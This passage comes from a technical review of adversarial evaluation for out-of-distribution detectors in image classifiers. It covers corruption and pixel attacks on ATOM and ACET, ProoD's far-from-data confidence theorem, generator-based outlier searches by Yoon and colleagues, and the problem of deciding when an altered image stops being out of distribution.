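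| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 89.29% | 54.19% | 59.45% | 38.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 93.06% | 71.96% | 88.03% | 69.15% |

The corruption results are reliable because the attack uses no gradients and tries all 75 copies, which finds the exact worst case among them. However, real fog varies more than the five strengths tested. For ATOM and ACET, the last two columns come from the PGD attack that later proved too weak, so the true values may be far lower. The near-zero figures for the other two detectors don't need retesting, because the attack clearly worked on them.

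The original results already showed signs of the problem. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and crops from LSUN as OOD data, corruption alone lowered ATOM's AUROC to 96.75%, and adding the pixel attack lowered it only to 96.49%.

Against a version of ATOM trained without outlier mining, the combined attack was weaker than the pixel attack alone, leaving an average AUROC of 72.62% rather than 68.64%. This can happen because the combined attack must start from a corrupted copy, and the copy with the highest score is not always the best starting point. A stronger attack would run PGD from the original and from several of the copies, then keep the best result.

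A combined attack can expose failures that separate tests miss. With SVHN as the in-distribution data, ATOM's AUROC was 98.52% under corruption alone and 98.00% under the pixel attack alone, and it accepted 5.47% and 7.02% of the OOD images at the usual threshold. Under both together, its AUROC was 49.52% and it accepted 96.33% of the OOD images.

The corruption results also give sounder evidence for outlier mining than the pixel attacks did. On CIFAR-100 under corruption, adversarial training without mining had an AUROC of 58.61%, mining without adversarial training had 65.70%, and ATOM, which uses both, had 71.96%. Weak gradients cannot explain these differences, but chance may account for part of them because Chen and colleagues trained each version only once.

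The test corrupts only OOD images, so a detector that rejected every foggy image would score very well on it. That detector would be useless on the road, where fog affects ID images too. A full test would also corrupt the ID images and report how many the detector still accepts.

### Inputs far from all the data

An ordinary ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from all the training data in almost any direction. ProoD provably avoids this, by a theorem separate from its certificate for small perturbations.

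The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies one linear formula, plus a constant, in each. As the factor $\beta$ grows, the scaled input $\beta x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves.

ProoD's discriminator has only negative weights in its last layer. If $a_j(x)\geq0$ are the outputs of the last hidden layer, the discriminator's raw output is

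$$g(x)=b-\sum_j|w_j|\,a_j(x).$$

In the final region, the hidden outputs are $\beta\,Ux+d$ for some fixed matrix $U$ and vector $d$. They can never be negative, however large $\beta$ gets, so no entry of $Ux$ is negative. If at least one entry is positive, $g(\beta x)$ falls without limit and the discriminator's probability $D(\beta x)$ tends to 0. ProoD then gives every class the same probability:

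$$\lim_{\beta\to\infty}p_k(\beta x)=\frac1K\qquad\text{if }Ux\neq0.$$

A discriminator with two ReLU units shows why the condition matters. Let $g=3-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. In the direction $(1,1)$, $g$ falls to $-7$ at $\beta=5$, which puts $D$ below 0.1%. In the direction $(-1,-1)$, both units output zero, so $Ux=0$ and $D$ stays at 95% however large $\beta$ gets.

The theorem ensures low confidence only in directions that meet its condition, and it does not establish how many do, although Meinke and colleagues write that it ensures low confidence in most directions. In this example, a quarter of all directions fail the condition. For the real network, the evidence that nearly all directions are safe comes from experiments.

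In one of these, they searched for directions in which $D$ stays high. They started from a random point on a sphere of radius 100 and took 20,000 gradient steps to raise $g$, then moved the point out to radius 1,000 and took 20,000 more. They repeated this for 100 directions and followed each one further out. Even the highest $D$ among the 100 fell to 0.

Vanishing gradients are less of a problem here than in most attacks. When all the last hidden units are off, the gradient is zero, but the search has already succeeded because $g$ equals $b$, its highest possible value. The search could still stop at a local maximum below $b$, and 100 directions cover little of a space with thousands of dimensions.

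The same search cannot test GOOD, because in every distant region that Meinke and colleagues examined, the units in GOOD's last hidden layer were all off and its gradients were exactly zero. GOOD's confidence stayed low in those regions, but no theorem rules out a direction in which its confidence rises.

The theorem has little bearing on ordinary image attacks. Pixel values stop at 1, so an image multiplied by a large factor is no longer valid. The theorem also gives only a limit, not the distance at which confidence becomes low. It is more relevant to sensor readings with no fixed range.

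CCU's guarantee for inputs far from the training data implies little about nearby ones. Meinke and colleagues describe CCU as modeling the density of ID data and outliers with mixtures of normal distributions, which provably lowers its confidence on distant inputs. Yet the pixel attack by Chen and colleagues reduced its AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 98.92% to 0.35%. The theorem still holds because it does not cover those images. A photograph changed by at most 8/255 is still close to other photographs, where the mixtures are too crude to separate ID from OOD images.

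Liang and colleagues, by contrast, could not break CCU. They attribute this to its mixtures working directly on the pixels, while their attack exploits networks that compress an image into fewer numbers. The starting image may also have mattered. They started from random noise in their CIFAR-10 tests of ODIN and Mahalanobis distance, and if they did the same with CCU, they attacked it where its guarantee is most useful.

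### Searching a space of outliers

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, search a whole space of outliers for ones a detector accepts. A generator turns a short code $c$ into an image $I(c)$, and they look for the code whose image has the highest detection score.

The tests used three generators. The first takes five numbers and rotates an OOD image by up to 45 degrees, shifts it by up to 10 pixels, resizes it and slants it. The second takes four numbers and changes the image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The third is StyleGAN2, a network trained on the OOD set, which creates new images from codes of 64 numbers.

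The search draws codes with probability proportional to $e^{h(I(c))/T}$, which favours images with high scores:

1. Start from a random code.
2. Add a little Gaussian noise to the code and score the new image.
3. If the score rises, move to the new code. If it falls by $\Delta$, move there anyway with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.
4. Repeat for 2,000 steps and keep the highest-scoring image.

Yoon and colleagues rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1 and set $T=1$. The search therefore accepts a drop of 1 about 37% of the time and a drop of 3 about 5% of the time, which helps it leave a local peak. The search needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it.

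With 5,000 searches per detector and generator, this test has to score 10 million images. At the speeds Yoon and colleagues report, that takes under two hours for ATOM but about three days for CSI, the slowest detector they timed.

The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. CSI compares features that a network learned without labels.

| Detector | Clean | Pixel attack, 0.01 | Shape | Colour | StyleGAN2 |
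|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD₈₀ | 94.3% | 71.4% | 56.5% | 66.4% | 51.5% |
| ACET | 96.6% | 90.5% | 75.3% | 86.8% | 42.5% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.3% | 58.1% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

GOOD is certified against pixel changes, but changing the shape of the house numbers reduced its performance to near chance. Yoon and colleagues conclude that training against one kind of change does not necessarily protect against others. CSI's results are consistent with this, since it resisted changes of shape and colour, probably because its training uses similar changes, but was much weaker against pixel attacks.

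The search also shows what kind of image fools each detector. Mahalanobis distance accepted pink and cyan images with high confidence. Among OOD faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, ACET tended to accept those with one particular expression. Images that fooled one detector often fooled similarly built ones, such as GOOD, ACET and Outlier Exposure. But Outlier Exposure and CSI each detected the worst-case images found for the other.

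The pixel column comes from an attack without gradients, which Yoon and colleagues expect to be weaker than one with full access. This attack left ATOM at 99.2%, but when Meinke and colleagues retested the released model with the same budget and OOD set, it fell to 8.6%. The table therefore does not show that ATOM is more vulnerable to changes of shape than to changes of individual pixels.

The StyleGAN2 column measures something different from the others. For shape and colour, each search is tied to its own OOD image, but all 5,000 StyleGAN2 searches cover the same space. If every search found the highest-scoring image in that space, they would all end with the same score, and the AUROC would be the share of ID images that score higher. This is the single-worst-input measure that Meinke and colleagues decided against.

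The reported AUROC therefore depends on how well the searches maximized the detector's score. ATOM's AUROC is 61.6%, but only about 1,520 of the 10,000 ID test images scored higher than the highest-scoring generated image. If every search had reached at least that image's score, the AUROC would have been about 15% or less. By comparison, 6,203 ID test images scored higher than the highest-scoring unaltered SVHN image. For CEDA, the count fell from 3,348 with unaltered images to 0 with generated ones, so at least one generated image scored higher than every ID test image.

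The shape search raised CSI's AUROC on faces from 89.0% to 89.2%, although an attack should lower it. This is probably because the search starts from a random rotation and shift and may never return to the original image. Testers should make the easy fix of including the unaltered image among the candidates.

Newer detectors put more effort into choosing or altering their training outliers. Mirzaei and colleagues trained ALOE and ATD with SVHN, MNIST or Gaussian noise as training outliers instead of Tiny ImageNet. Both became notably worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack. In *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, Botschen (2025) alters synthetic outliers so that their energy scores are closer to those of in-distribution data, then trains on them. A search over shapes, colours and generated images would be a good test of whether such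 training helps with outliers unlike those used in training.

### When an altered image stops being OOD

An attacker who can change images without limit can replace every OOD image with the highest-scoring ID image. The worst-case AUC is then 0 even for a perfect detector, although the detector is right to accept that image.

A meaningful test has to leave such images out. If $R(z)$ contains the images that an attacker can make from $z$, and $O$ contains all images that really are OOD, the quantity of interest is

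$$\Pr\Big[h(x)>\max_{u\in R(z)\cap O}h(u)\Big].$$

The difficulty is $O$. A program that could tell whether an image belongs to it would already be a perfect detector.

Formal definitions are of limited help in deciding which inputs are OOD. Yoon and colleagues call an input OOD if the ID distribution could never produce it. Under that definition, nothing would be OOD if ID data followed a normal distribution, because a normal distribution can produce any input. Another definition counts an input as OOD if its probability density is below some threshold. But density depends on how the input is measured, so stretching the brightness scale can change which images count as OOD.

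Studies therefore use substitutes for $O$. The usual one is a fixed set of OOD images with a small budget around each, on the assumption that no image within the budget is ID. Chen and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their theoretical analysis. They model ID data as a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions, and allow almost no OOD data within a distance of

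$$\tau=\sigma\sqrt d+\sigma\gamma+\epsilon\sqrt d$$

from its centre. Most ID data lie about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the centre, $\sigma\gamma$ is a safety margin, and $\epsilon\sqrt d$ is the farthest that a pixel budget of $\epsilon$ can move an input. Even after an attack, nearly all OOD inputs are still outside the ID region by the full margin.

Real image collections have no such gap. Places365 includes scenes such as airfields and harbours, so some of its pictures may show aeroplanes or ships, which are CIFAR-10 classes. A handwritten letter O can be identical to a zero, so part of GOOD's poor result at telling digits from letters was unavoidable.

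A few wrongly labelled images can determine a maximum even when they hardly affect an average. If five of 5,000 OOD images actually show an ID class, removing them changes the AUROC by at most 0.1 points. But one of the five may well have the highest score, in which case a search for the worst outlier returns that image as the detector's worst failure.

Other studies rely on people to judge the altered images. Liang and colleagues argue that OOD images have no natural perturbation budget, because an altered OOD image may look like anything that is not ID, whereas an altered panda must still look like a panda. They limited the $\ell_2$ size of their changes and also looked at the results. They report that the images made from random noise in their ImageNet tests were not recognisable to people.

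On small images, their budget alone could not have ensured this. In the CIFAR-10 tests, they allowed changes of up to 10 in $\ell_2$ length. Suppose the noise is uniform and a photograph has an average brightness of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The noise and the photograph are then about 21 apart, so an attacker could move the noise 47% of the way to the photograph. The result would be almost half photograph, and a person might recognise what it shows. On their larger ImageNet pictures, even the largest budget, 30, covers about 20% of the distance.

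Liang and colleagues report that the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked like noise. The budget could not guarantee that, so someone had to check.

Human judgement has its own weaknesses. Researchers who inspect the results of their own attack have a stake in the result, and judging medical scans may require a specialist. People can also disagree about what they are judging, since a cartoon of a dog belongs to the class "dog" but hardly to a distribution of dog photographs.

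A fairer check would mix successful attack images with unaltered ID and OOD images, hide where each came from, and ask several people whether each image shows one of the ID classes. Their answers on the unaltered images show how often they make mistakes. Suppose a detector accepts 80% of the attacked images and people judge 15% of those to be ID. The other 85% of the accepted images, or 68% of all attacked images, are real failures.

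One way to try to avoid the problem is to train the generator only on OOD images, such as house numbers, but it can still produce other images. The search by Yoon and colleagues found codes that made StyleGAN2 produce noise, and they found no way to prevent this. They kept the noise images because noise is not ID either. That is safe with CIFAR-10, but a generator trained on a broader collection that includes a few dogs might produce more dogs, and a search for high scores would favour those images. A narrow generator avoids this risk but covers less, since one trained on house numbers will never produce a mailbox. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect result in their test would not guarantee that a detector catches every outlier.

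Liang and colleagues argue that no experiment can prove that a detector catches, say, 90% of OOD images, because there are far too many to test. They are right about all possible images, but a test can support a claim about images from a named source. If a detector rejects all 3,000 images drawn at random from one collection, its failure rate on that collection is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the images are attacked first, this bound holds only for that attack.
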